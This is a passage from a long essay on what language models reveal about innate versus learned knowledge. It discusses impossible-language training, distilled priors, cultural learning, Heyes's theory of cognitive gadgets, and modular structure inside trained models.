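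The training set-up may matter as well. Kallini and colleagues gradually increased the step size at the start of training. Ziv and colleagues did not, and they also used a different method of cutting text into tokens. They acknowledge that such choices could reverse the results, but argue that a sound measure of human-like bias should not be so fragile. Another reason for caution comes from *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), in which GPT-2 had a final loss of 0.83 on natural language and 1.81 on reversed sentences, a far larger gap than the other groups found for reversal. The study had only one training run per language, so it is unknown how much the gap would vary between runs.

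If GPT-2 had no preference for real languages over impossible ones, it would be a poor model of a child but a more general learner. Its grammatical successes would then be harder to attribute to a hidden bias, so the finding would not save the argument for innate grammar. Chemla worked on both papers, and their arguments are in tension. If selection has given transformers biases that suit human language, they should prefer real languages to impossible ones, and the lack of such a preference would make it harder to argue that selection gave them those biases.

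### Word order without direct examples

Another approach is to train a model on ordinary text with a pattern removed and see whether the model still prefers that pattern. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs" and not "fluffy two dogs". Across languages, adjectives tend to be closest to the noun, then numerals, then words such as "this" and "those". People who learn invented languages prefer orders that follow this pattern, even when the lessons never combine two of these modifiers and the learners' own language doesn't follow the pattern.

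Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, gave models a similar lesson. They took 100 million tokens of English Wikipedia and rewrote noun phrases with two or more of these modifiers so that only one remained. "Two fluffy dogs" would become "two dogs" in one sentence and "fluffy dogs" in another. They then tested the models on 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of the modifiers:

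| Model size | Preferred the human-like order | With "those" and a numeral |
|---|---|---|
| 52 million weights | 76.0% | 94% |
| 110 million weights | 73.3% | 94% |
| 350 million weights | 70.0% | 80% |

One possible explanation is that adjectives are more closely tied to particular nouns than numerals are, so a model learns to keep them together. But the strength of these ties predicted the models' choices only 52% to 54% of the time.

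The result shows that a model can acquire a human-like preference without direct examples, which counts against the need for an innate rule. It doesn't show that the preference was there before training. The researchers did not count "the" as a modifier, so phrases such as "the two dogs" stayed in the text. A model could have treated "those" like "the". The models' preference was also weakest for phrases with "this" or "those" and an adjective, where people's preference is usually strongest. A stricter test would use a language with the opposite order, since people keep their preference even then.

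### Measuring how much bias is needed

Researchers can give a network a known bias and measure the effect, rather than argue about what bias a transformer already has. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) did this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. The bias they used was a *prior*, the probability that a learner gives to each possibility before it sees any data. Their prior covered simple artificial languages, such as the one whose strings are AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, and favoured languages with short descriptions.

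They transferred it in three steps:

1. They drew a language at random from the prior and generated example strings.
2. They trained a temporary copy of the network on some of the strings and tested it on others.
3. They adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would learn that language better.

After 25,000 rounds, the network had a starting point from which it could learn such languages quickly. On 56 test languages, it needed about as few examples as a Bayesian program that Piantadosi had developed with a colleague. An ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many. The method worked less well with transformers than with the recurrent networks McCoy and Griffiths used.

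The benefit for English was much smaller. In the 2023 version of their paper, McCoy and Griffiths trained networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children. The distilled prior lowered perplexity from 19.75 to 19.67, an improvement of about 0.004 nats per word. With a smaller network and one thirty-second of the text, perplexity fell from 57.4 to 51.2, or about 0.11 nats per word. The prior helped most in small networks with little text and in large networks with a lot of text, but had little effect in large networks with little text. They suspect that a large network needs a fair amount of English to adjust from a starting point suited to tiny artificial languages. The prior also helped networks handle repeated structures, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen".

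McCoy and Griffiths propose using the method to compare theories of language acquisition. Researchers could distil a general preference for simplicity into one network and detailed grammatical constraints into another, then train both on the language children hear. If the first network's learning were as child-like as the second's, the case for innate grammar would be much weaker.

This comparison depends on what the procedure has transferred. Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue in their *Comment* on the paper that the procedure supplies only a good starting point, because later training still minimises prediction loss with no term for the prior. When they trained the networks for longer, performance on new strings got worse, most clearly in languages with a wide variety of strings. They also tested a language in which some number of As must be followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000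 examples, none with more than 16 As, the network scored perfectly on the 25 most common strings. But it placed the end of the string correctly only up to 38 As, whereas a learner that had found the rule could go on indefinitely. This failure is a serious problem for the claim that the network had acquired the Bayesian prior, but a smaller one for using the network as a model of people, who also lose track of long dependencies.

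Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz found in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) that training on a single artificial language could help as much as training on 5,000, if that language encouraged the network to develop a useful mechanism such as a counter. The network may therefore gain a few reusable mechanisms rather than a set of expectations about languages. A counter would be useful for many tasks besides grammar, so a learner could inherit one without inheriting anything specific to language. Nobody has yet shown that such mechanisms would be enough to learn English from what a child hears.

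## Whether language models learn from the world or from human minds

Innate knowledge could also enter a language model through its training text, which people wrote. If evolution gave people specialised mechanisms for recognising kin, choosing food and catching cheaters, their writing reflects those mechanisms, and a network could learn the distinctions the mechanisms make by predicting the words. This is probably the best defence of evolutionary psychology against the evidence from language models, because its proponents can accept everything the models can do and deny only that general learning alone produced those abilities.

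### The rule against shell games

Under one of Tooby and Cosmides's evolvability rules, a theory that relies on copying must explain how the people being copied got their knowledge. They wrote that "if the blind lead the blind, there is no advantage to imitation", and called it a "shell game" to attribute adaptive knowledge to the social world without explaining how it got there.

Suppose a language model advises a woman not to marry her brother. An identical network trained on the writings of an intelligent species whose siblings normally mate would probably respond to the same plan with approval. The training procedure is the same in both cases, so the information about siblings must have come from the writers.

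The writers' knowledge of the rule then needs explaining, and natural selection is only one possible explanation. They may have an evolved aversion to incest, but they may also have learned a norm or read about genetics. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel gives an example of knowledge passed down through culture, taken from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody could work out alone how to find a seal in the Arctic, kill it and prepare the meat safely, so people copied their elders and made small improvements over many generations. Training text contains a great deal of such knowledge, along with chess openings and tax law. A model's grasp of a distinction therefore cannot show that the distinction began with an evolved mechanism.

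The defence also concedes that a general learner can acquire human categories from text, even if evolved minds put them there. Tooby and Cosmides thought that people need evolved frames even to learn from one another, and that a psychology without them "cannot even explain how humans learn their culture or their language". They named two possible sources for the first frames, a programmer for a machine and natural selection for an organism. But no programmer told language models what a sibling or a debt is. The networks learned such categories from text, although they needed far more of it than a child could hear.

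### Language models as cultural technologies

Some researchers think the most important fact about these models is that they depend on people. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares them to writing, print and markets. A language model condenses what many people have written, much as a market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is getting help from thousands of earlier job applicants. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, describes the models as "a new form of information retrieval" rather than minds.

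Farrell and colleagues distinguish between learning from other people and finding things out about the world, which is a different contrast from the one between general and specialised learning. They argue that "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation".

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, tested whether models can find new uses for familiar objects. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but only the teapot would work. The researchers gave such problems to 42 children aged 3 to 7, 30 adults and five models. They also asked which object goes best with the usual tool.

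| Participant | Chose the object that goes with the tool | Chose the object that would work |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Random guessing would score 33%, so text-davinci-003 must have strongly favored the wrong objects. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of language may not be enough for this kind of innovation.

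The results support that conclusion only weakly. GPT-4 scored 9.3 points below the children, but the standard errors of the two scores combine to about 5.3 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Its gap of nearly 20 points from the adults is too large to be due to chance. Scores rose from 9% for text-davinci-003 to 76% for GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than four months later. That rapid improvement does not suggest a fixed limit on what such models can learn, though GPT-4 had also trained on images, which may have helped. All five models are now several generations old, and the mathematical discoveries of 2026 are better evidence of what newer models can do.

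Choosing a tool is also easier than inventing one. *Eureka!* describes an experiment, first used with crows, in which children had to bend a pipe cleaner into a hook to lift a bucket out of a tube. The youngest struggled, but nearly all the children succeeded after someone showed them how. *Imitation by combination* reports that San children in southern Africa, who have few manufactured toys, are also poor at inventing tools, and that independent invention is rare even among adults. Humans therefore rely on other people's discoveries too, so this reliance separates language models from humans less clearly than the cultural-technology view suggests.

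Yiu and colleagues also describe experiments with a machine that lights up when someone puts the right block, or sometimes the right combination of blocks, on it. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying different blocks. Language models given written descriptions of the children's trials failed to work it out, but they couldn't choose their own trials. Two reinforcement learning programs that could choose their own trials also did much worse than the children, even after training on all the possible kinds of rule. This suggests that a learner needs to make good use of the results of its actions as well as be able to act.

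### Sutton's objection about goals

Rich Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", made a more basic objection in the interview with Patel. He argued that a model of the world predicts what will happen, while a language model predicts what a person would say. Its training data show what somebody did in a situation, but not what the right thing to do was. Without a goal, he said, there is no right answer to check what the model has learned against.

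Patel replied that predicting the next token is a goal. Sutton disagreed, because predicting tokens does not influence them. Patel then pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of solving problems correctly. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but considered mathematics a special case because the consequences of mathematical assumptions can be computed, whereas those of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

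Sutton is right that pretraining does not give a model a goal of its own, since prediction loss does not depend on whether the man in a story escapes the lion. But he underestimates what text contains. A report that a man ate some red berries and died records what happened in the world, even though somebody else experienced it. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that imitation can help models learn from real outcomes afterwards, which is how developers now combine pretraining with reinforcement learning.

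Sutton's alternative also leaves open what should count as a reward, a question Tooby and Cosmides asked about animals. When Patel asked what reward a general agent should have, Sutton called the choice arbitrary. He said it could be winning for a chess player, getting nuts for a squirrel, or pleasure and the absence of pain for animals in general, perhaps with an added reward for understanding their surroundings. The choice is not arbitrary for a real squirrel, because a reward for nuts alone would not make it raise its young.

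### Learning without human examples

AlphaZero and its relatives are the clearest evidence that a general learner can do without human examples. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning from human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It learned to judge positions by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

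DeepMind did supply the rules and the definition of winning. The program also needed so much practice that a person playing ten games a day would take more than 1,300 years to play as many. Patel mentions another limit, which the philosopher Toby Ord noticed. The general method of MuZero, a later DeepMind program, produced a separate specialist for each game. Sutton replied that the method itself is general and that DeepMind had not been trying to build one agent for all the games.

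A language model that has already learned from human writing can also improve through reinforcement learning with checkable answers, without human examples at that stage. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced R1-Zero, which it had built from a model trained on trillions of tokens, most of them written by people. In the further training, DeepSeek rewarded correct answers without first giving the model worked solutions to learn from. Its score on a difficult American mathematics contest for school students rose from 15.6% to 71%.

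This start matters because post-training compares each answer's reward with the average, so a model whose attempts all fail learns nothing. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have about one chance in 10⁵⁰ of producing a particular ten-token answer. Now suppose a pretrained model solves a problem once in 20 attempts. The chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

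1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96%

Training then has a success to reinforce. Go does not need this head start, because one player wins even when both play at random.

Other networks learn from data that are not language. Protein models learn to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and so learn which parts of a protein touch when it folds. Human minds did not produce protein sequences, but natural selection did, so the data consist largely of proteins that worked. Weather models, such as Google's MetNet models, learn from measurements of an atmosphere that neither human minds nor natural selection designed. They show that a general learner can find useful structure in the physical world, though people still choose what to measure and what to predict.

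Video of everyday life is closer to what a child experiences than text is. In 2024, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on 200 hours of video from a camera on one child's head. The networks had no labels and no built-in knowledge of particular subjects, yet they learned broad categories of objects. The best reached about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on a standard collection of photographs. This is good evidence that general learning can find such categories without text. But the child decided where to look, so an evolved mind helped select the data.

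### A discovery that was not in the text

If language models could only reproduce what people already know, they could not settle questions that no mathematician had been able to answer. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would be true of every arrangement.

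In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models, built for general reasoning and not specifically for mathematics, had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Since 2^0.014 ≈ 1.01, this means about 1% more pairs for each doubling of the number of points, a figure that The Decoder also attributes to Sawin.

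*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains how the proof works. Points in a plane can stand for numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The number (3 + 4i)/5 is exactly one unit from zero, because (3/5)² + (4/5)² = 1. Adding it to any point gives another point one unit away, so a set with many such numbers can produce many pairs of points one unit apart. Erdős's grid uses the simplest number system that contains i. The model used a series of systems whose *degree*, a measure of their complexity, grows without limit. Its reasoning included the suggestion that a very high degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

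The model could not have copied this answer, because nobody had found it and most experts probably believed the conjecture. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a system based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro later arrived at the same central construction without internet access. Yiu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that language models "are not innovators themselves". That is no longer true by their definition, which requires inferences that go beyond information already acquired.

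The discovery still depended heavily on human work. Number theorists already knew how to build the number systems in the proof, and Alon and colleagues trace several crucial ideas to earlier mathematicians. People had also posed the question and decided what counts as a proof. Letting the degree grow without limit was new to this problem. The result is strong evidence that a general learner can go beyond its teachers' conclusions, but it does not show that the learner could have done so without their concepts.

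### Facts, concepts and standards

Text can transmit facts, concepts for describing the world, and standards for judging what is worth doing. The evolved-minds defence works better for some of these than for others.

| What text transmits | Example | Has a general learner acquired it without human examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Where rain will fall in the next few hours | Yes, from measurements |
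| Concepts | A strong position in Go, or a cheater | Yes for games and some visible objects, but not clearly for social life |
| Standards | A brother's hunger is a reason to help him | No, designers have supplied the goal |

The defence is weakest for facts. Even the harm of inbreeding, which no single family could detect, would show up in records of a million families. A lone animal therefore lacks data, not a specialised way of learning.

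The evidence that a general learner can discover concepts on its own is mixed. AlphaGo Zero developed its own ways to judge a Go position, and the networks trained on the child's video learned categories of objects. Social concepts such as debt and betrayal are harder to learn because they depend on what people want and expect from one another. Language models have learned to use these concepts, but from writers who already had them. Nobody yet knows how many of these concepts a general learner would discover by living among others.

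The defence works best for standards. Text expresses many different standards, and pretraining teaches a model to continue a miser's words as well as a saint's. Developers then decide which standards an assistant should follow. Their own preferences come partly from evolved motives, such as concern for children and a dislike of pain, and partly from culture. This supports the error argument's claim that a learner must get its criteria of success from somewhere, but not the argument's conclusion that each criterion needs a separate mechanism.

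### A test with raw experience

A more decisive test would train a general learner on raw experience, with a minimal reward and nothing to imitate. David Silver, lead author of *Reward Is Enough*, has founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, that is attempting something similar. Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it is building a "superlearner" with no pretraining and no imitation. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first major funding round (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026). Silver was often considered one of the most dogmatic supporters of reinforcement learning, arguing that only this method could produce AI that surpasses human knowledge (Fortune, 2026).

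Even if it succeeds, it may not settle the argument about evolution. The person who trains such a system chooses its reward, and Huang and Lin describe the agent as learning "in a world built to teach it". The designers of that world could supply much of the guidance that natural selection gave to animals. Khurram Javed, who founded a company with Sutton, makes a similar point about self-driving cars in Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Engineers train the cars in a simulation and add human knowledge each time they correct the simulation for differing too much from real roads.

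A cleaner experiment would use simulated animals that must find food, escape predators, mate and raise young. Each would start with the same general learning procedure and be rewarded only for relieving hunger and avoiding pain. The researchers would fix the world and the learning procedure in advance, and give each animal a single lifetime of experience. If Tooby and Cosmides are right, the animals might become good at finding food, but they would neglect their young and the population would die out.

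The researchers could then add one reward at a time, such as comfort from being near an infant, until the population could sustain itself. If a few broad rewards were enough, the result would favour Chiappe and MacDonald's theory of general learning guided by evolved motives. If the animals needed hundreds of rewards, or also needed specialised learning procedures, the result would favour Tooby and Cosmides. In another version, young animals could copy their elders. If they then needed fewer built-in rewards, copying would not merely shift the explanation from the young to their elders, because the researchers could trace each useful habit back to the animal that first discovered it.

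## Specialised mechanisms built by culture

Copying can spread ways of thinking as well as useful habits. In her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*, the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued that culture, more than genes, built most of the mental abilities that set people apart from other animals. A *cognitive gadget* is a specialised mental mechanism that general learning builds from information supplied by other people. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, Heyes (2019) compared beliefs and skills to grain, and the mechanisms that process them to a mill. She thinks culture shapes both, whereas most researchers on cultural evolution had assumed that culture supplies the grain and genes supply the mill. She agrees with Cosmides and Tooby that adults have specialised mechanisms, but disagrees about where they come from.

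### The starter kit

Heyes (2020) does not think that newborns are blank slates. In her theory, genes supply a starter kit that is much like a chimpanzee's, with a few small but important changes:

| Part of the kit | Change in people | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Temperament | More tolerance of others and more interest in social rewards | Human skulls have become less masculine over the past 200,000 years, which suggests less aggression |
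| Attention | A preference for faces and voices from birth | Newborns suck harder to hear speech than to hear similar artificial sounds |
| General abilities | Faster learning of associations, better working memory and self-control | People have a disproportionately large prefrontal cortex |

A small bias can lead to a more complex ability. Suppose a baby likes looking at faces. When an adult's eyes move, they often turn towards something interesting, so the baby is rewarded for looking the same way. By two to four months, babies tend to follow another person's gaze. An adult's glance is more likely to lead to something interesting if it comes after eye contact, and by about a year babies follow those glances more readily. Heyes argues that ordinary reinforcement learning could produce this sequence from the initial liking for faces.

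The kit is not purely domain-general, because it includes a preference for faces, which applies to only one kind of object. In a commentary on Heyes, Gian Domenico Iannetti and Giorgio Vallortigara cited recordings of brain activity in babies one to four days old. The babies' brains responded more strongly to an upright face-like pattern than to an inverted one, in a network that largely overlaps with the one adults use for faces. Heyes replied that an inborn preference for faces would produce this result. Her reply is fair, but it means that selection did build something specifically for faces, and that she disagrees with evolutionary psychologists about how much more it built.

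In *Testing cognitive gadgets*, Heyes (2019) wrote that she would change her account if people turned out to inherit specific predispositions to develop specialised mechanisms. Her critics have proposed some candidates. In *Rethinking Cultural Evolutionary Psychology*, Nichols, Moll and Mackey (2019) object that she neglects joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and know they are doing so. Dan Sperber pointed out that evolution could give one general learning procedure different starting assumptions for different subjects. Evidence that children learn an ability by association or statistical inference does not rule out such inherited assumptions.

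### Reading

Reading is Heyes's clearest case, since writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old. A child begins with eyesight and a spoken language. Adults demonstrate which letters go with which sounds, correct mistakes and offer encouragement. With practice, the child learns to turn print into speech automatically, and an area on the left side of the brain responds more strongly to written sentences than it does in people who cannot read. Some people also inherit dyslexia, a difficulty with reading. Researchers have treated similar facts about theory of mind, which Heyes calls *mindreading*, as signs that it is innate. Reading has the same features even though it is learned, so they are poor evidence of innateness.

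Iannetti and Vallortigara objected that this brain area also responds to images unrelated to words. Sperber added that the area originally helped people identify the outlines of objects, and that writing systems use this ability. Both points count against the idea that culture can build a mechanism from nothing, but Heyes claims only that it can build a new system from old parts.

A more serious weakness of the comparison with reading is that speech is far older than writing. Eva Jablonka, Simona Ginsburg and Daniel Dor argued that language probably began at least half a million years ago and became essential to human life. Selection would then have favoured anyone who learned it with less effort. This process, called *genetic assimilation*, gradually brings a learned ability under genetic control. Heyes looked for signs of it, such as faster learning in natural conditions than in unnatural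 ones, and found none. She suggests that gadgets resist assimilation because they have to keep up with fast-changing customs and skills. This is plausible for dance steps and vocabulary, but some things that children must learn hardly change, such as the fact that people act on false beliefs.

### Imitation

Imitation is the case for which Heyes gives the most detailed mechanism. When a boy sees men clasp their hands behind their backs and does the same, he cannot see his own hands. What he feels is nothing like what he sees, yet his brain somehow matches the two. One theory is that people have an innate device for this. Heyes's alternative, *associative sequence learning*, needs only the general process of association:

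1. A baby closes its hand while watching it. The sight of the movement and the command that produces it occur together, so the brain links them.
2. The baby cannot see its own face, but adults copy its expressions and mirrors reflect them. It therefore sees a smile while it is smiling, and links the two.
3. Later, the sight of someone else's smile activates the command to smile.
4. To copy something new, such as a dance, the child learns the order of the movements it sees, and the existing links turn each one into a movement of its own.

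If ordinary experience creates these links, unusual experience should change them. People normally copy a robot's movements less than a person's. According to Heyes, this difference disappeared after a short training session in which people made the same movements as a robot while watching it. Training can also reverse imitation. In 2007 Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Heyes taught people to move their little finger when they saw an index finger move, and vice versa. Afterwards, a muscle of the little finger responded more when they saw an index finger move than when they saw a little finger move.

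The theory also explains some failures to imitate. People who watched someone press a complicated sequence of keys could repeat it with their fingers in the same positions, but not with their hands crossed or with their thumbs. If the brain translated what it saw into an abstract plan, changing fingers should have mattered less.

These experiments show that experience can change imitation in adults, but not that experience creates it in babies, since an innate system could also be adjustable. Heyes replies that her theory predicted the results, while a theory of innate imitation has to be adjusted to fit them afterwards. The primatologist Andrew Whiten doubted that children have the experiences her theory requires. Adults may copy a baby's smile, but they rarely copy a toddler's arm movements, and a boy can't see his hands behind his back in an ordinary mirror. Heyes answered that children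 need links only for small units of movement, which they can combine in new ways. She agreed that researchers need more information about how often children have such experiences.

### Do newborns imitate?

Babies who could imitate at birth would not have had time to learn how. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that newborns copied several facial expressions and hand movements. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues published a much larger study, which tested babies on 11 gestures from one to nine weeks old and found no evidence that they imitated any of them.

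Meltzoff and colleagues replied in 2018 that the study had 11 design flaws that made imitation harder to detect. They reanalysed its data and found that the babies copied one gesture, sticking out the tongue, at all four ages tested. Iannetti and Vallortigara cite this reply as robust evidence that newborns can imitate.

But babies also stick out their tongues when they are excited, and Gerrans (2023), in *Cecelia Heyes's Cognitive Gadgets*, notes that a nearby face with its tongue out excites them. A baby could therefore seem to copy this gesture without being able to imitate. A better test uses at least two gestures. If babies open their mouths more after seeing an open mouth, and push out their lips more after seeing lips pushed out, excitement alone cannot explain both results. Heyes makes the same criticism of a study that reported imitation in newborn macaques, because the researchers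 measured only lip-smacking, a friendly gesture that a lonely monkey might make to anyone.

The evidence for a general ability to imitate at birth is therefore weak. This removes a major objection to Heyes's theory, although an innate ability to imitate could still appear later, as teeth do.

### What twins can and cannot show

If genes affect how well people imitate, identical twins should be more alike in this ability than fraternal twins. Heyes wrote in her book that they were not. The psychologist Marco Del Giudice pointed out that the study she cited had found the opposite and attributed about 30% of the variation among two-year-olds to genes. Heyes acknowledged the mistake but replied that her case for imitation rested on training experiments, and that the genes involved might affect attention or motivation.

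Del Giudice also explained why twin studies cannot settle the matter. Genes account for 40% to 50% of the variation in interest in and aptitude for chess, but nobody thinks humans evolved a mechanism for playing it. And if everyone had the same genes for an ability, genes would explain none of the differences between people, even if the ability were entirely innate.

### Mindreading

Heyes argues that children learn about minds largely from conversation. Her best evidence is from Nicaragua, where deaf people began to develop a new sign language in the late 1970s. The first group learned the language when it had few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and a second group learned it later, when it had more. The first group was about ten years older but did worse on a test of understanding that people can have false beliefs. If people learned how minds work through private reflection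 or by watching others, the extra ten years should have helped.

Morin (2019), in *Did social cognition evolve by cultural group selection?*, was not surprised that practice with words improves performance on verbal tests. He also objected to comparing mindreading with reading, because most societies in history had no writing, while mindreading may be universal. Social conditions affect when children develop mindreading, but they also affect the age of puberty, which few people would call a cultural invention. Heyes replied that culture affects how the components of mindreading develop and in what order, as well as when, and that some societies explain behaviour with few of the ideas about belief and desire that Westerners use.

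Heyes suspects that understanding other people (mindreading) seems easier to learn than reading partly because people overlook how hard it is. Children enjoy conversation, so nobody notices how much work they are doing, and schools measure reading much more carefully than anyone measures mindreading. Adults who watched a film of four people spending an evening together and answered questions about the characters' thoughts and feelings scored between 40% and 93%. Such variation fits a learned skill better than an innate one, though innate abilities can vary too.

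Evidence from infants is the main challenge. In wordless versions of the Sally and Anne task, infants too young to discuss beliefs look towards the object's old location when the person returns, as though they expect the person to search there. Apes do the same. Heyes suggests that they may simply have associated the person with the place where the person last looked, which requires no idea of belief. People may instead have two systems, an early one that guides where they look and a later one that they can put into words. Morin initially supported the research on infants but came to doubt it, partly because other laboratories had trouble reproducing a famous result.

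### Grammar that children share

Heyes is more cautious about language, a subject on which she calls herself an outsider. She cites evidence that people use the same general sequence-learning ability for artificial and real grammars, and that children with specific language impairment also have difficulties outside language. She also cites studies in which adults frequently corrected children's grammar. If these studies are typical, Tooby and Cosmides were wrong to treat such correction as unavailable to children.

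Gerrans thinks Heyes still has to explain why children who speak unrelated languages follow the same subtle rules. His example, from the linguist Stephen Crain, is "he said he did not order either pasta or sushi". English- and Mandarin-speaking children interpret such sentences the same way, and Chomskyan linguists take this as evidence of an innate language system.

Logic may explain part of this result. If "or" means that at least one of two things is true, then "not (A or B)" means "not A and not B", so the man ordered neither dish. A child with general logical abilities could reach this interpretation in any language, but would still have to learn the grammatical fact that "not" applies to the whole phrase "pasta or sushi". Gerrans also notes that *Merge*, the operation that Chomsky now puts at the centre of language, combines two items into a larger unit and can repeat this indefinitely.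 As described, it could combine representations of any kind, so even an innate Merge need not be specific to language.

### Can gadgets evolve?

Tooby and Cosmides would ask how the first people acquired these abilities, if everyone else learned them from others. Heyes answers that natural selection can act on culture as well as on genes. Suppose that one group's children spend more time dancing and drilling together than another's. These children form more links between seeing a movement and making it, become better at imitation, and grow up to hunt and fight together more effectively. Their group attracts more members or founds more new groups, and its customs spread with it, even if nobody understands why the dancing helps.

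Morin replied that the gadgets with the best historical records did not spread in this way. At most four civilisations invented writing independently. The Egyptian, Sumerian and Maya civilisations fell, but an alphabet that began in Egypt spread to peoples with no ties to Egypt. A few people typically put a writing system together, so individual inventors also mattered. Heyes answered that although people now design reading lessons, she knows of no one who designed lessons in imitation or mindreading. She added that she uses a broad definition of group selection. Morin had already warned that a definition broad enough to include copying between unrelated groups would leave the theory with no specific claim.

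The spread of an ability cannot by itself reveal whether selection caused it. Suppose that 50 people use method A and 50 use method B:

- *Selection:* each user of A teaches three pupils and each user of B teaches one, and all the pupils copy faithfully. There are now 150 users of A and 50 of B, so A has risen from 50% to 75%.
- *Transformation:* everyone teaches two pupils, but half of B's pupils find A easier and switch to it. There are again 150 users of A and 50 of B.

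The second process needs no competition between groups or teachers, but something must make learners prefer A. This might be an innate bias or the fact that A works better.

Another worry is that people may copy one another too inaccurately for improvements to last. Heyes replies that children learn the same thing many times and from many people. Suppose a gesture has two versions and each demonstration shows the right one 70% of the time. A child who copies a single demonstration will be wrong 30% of the time, but one who adopts the most common version in 11 independent demonstrations will be wrong only about 8% of the time. This makes reliable transmission plausible, as long as most errors do not go in the same direction. Morin agrees that repetition can keep traditions stable, but he takes this as a reason to doubt that culture needs special mechanisms for faithful copying.

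Morin's objections weaken Heyes's account of how gadgets spread historically more than her account of how children acquire them. Even if competition between groups did not spread gadgets, each child could still acquire them through general learning and contact with other people.

### What language models add

Language models are a clear example of general learning turning culture into specialised skill. Training uses text to build mechanisms or, in Heyes's comparison, uses grain to build a mill. A trained model has abilities that its random starting weights lacked, even if it is also a cultural technology, as Farrell and colleagues argue. Gerrans cites a study in which GPT-4 passed classic mindreading tests about as often as seven-year-olds. Such tests are common in psychology textbooks, so familiarity may explain part of that success, but the model had no innate mindreading module to rely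 on.

This supports Heyes's claim that people's words contain enough information to teach some specialised skills. But the people who wrote the training text may have drawn on evolved mechanisms, so we cannot conclude from the models that culture invented those skills. The models are also weak evidence about how children learn, because a model is trained on far more words than a child hears and does not have to attract an adult's attention or discover that other people are worth listening to. Pretraining and associative learning are similar only in a broad sense. Both change the learner in response to the gap between what it expected and what happened, but gradient descent adjusts every weight in a large network, while an association links two events.

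Researchers could bring the comparison closer to childhood by repeating the Nicaraguan case with small models. They would train one model on as much conversation as a child hears, and another on the same conversations without sentences about what people think, know or want. They would then test both on unfamiliar stories about false beliefs, asking where each character will go so that the questions need no words for mental states. If only the first model succeeded, ordinary conversation would contain enough information to teach this part of mindreading. If neither did, children would need something more, which might come from their genes, from taking part in conversations, or from a more efficient way of learning.

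## Specialised structure inside trained models

General learning can give a language model specialised skills, but the model might use the same machinery for all of them. Its behaviour cannot show whether it does because, as Chemla and Nefdt pointed out, one large network can contain two independent ones. Suppose one network with 1,000 units in each layer can add, and another of the same size can conjugate verbs. An engineer could place them side by side in a network with 2,000 units in each layer. Of the 4 million possible connections between one layer and the next, 2 million would run between the two halves, and the engineer could set all of those to zero. Training might produce a similar division without anyone planning it.

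Chemla and Nefdt thought finding evidence for or against modules was mostly as hard in a network as in a brain. That seems too pessimistic, because researchers can record and change every unit in a network.

### The neurons behind 46 tasks

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for divisions inside language models like those in the human brain. Brain imaging suggests that people use largely separate networks of brain regions for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about other people and reasoning about physical objects. The researchers chose 46 tasks to match these four domains, although many of the tasks had never been tested on people's brains. They gave the tasks to six models with 24 to 123 billion weights, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. None of the models has built-in modules for the four domains.

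Each task consisted of pairs of similar problems with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The researchers gave each neuron a score:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × slope

The slope measures how much the model's preference for the right answer rises with the neuron's activation. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its slope is 0.4, its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron whose activation differs more between the two words still scores zero if it doesn't affect the verb. This method, called *attribution patching*, estimates every neuron's importance without changing the neurons one at a time.

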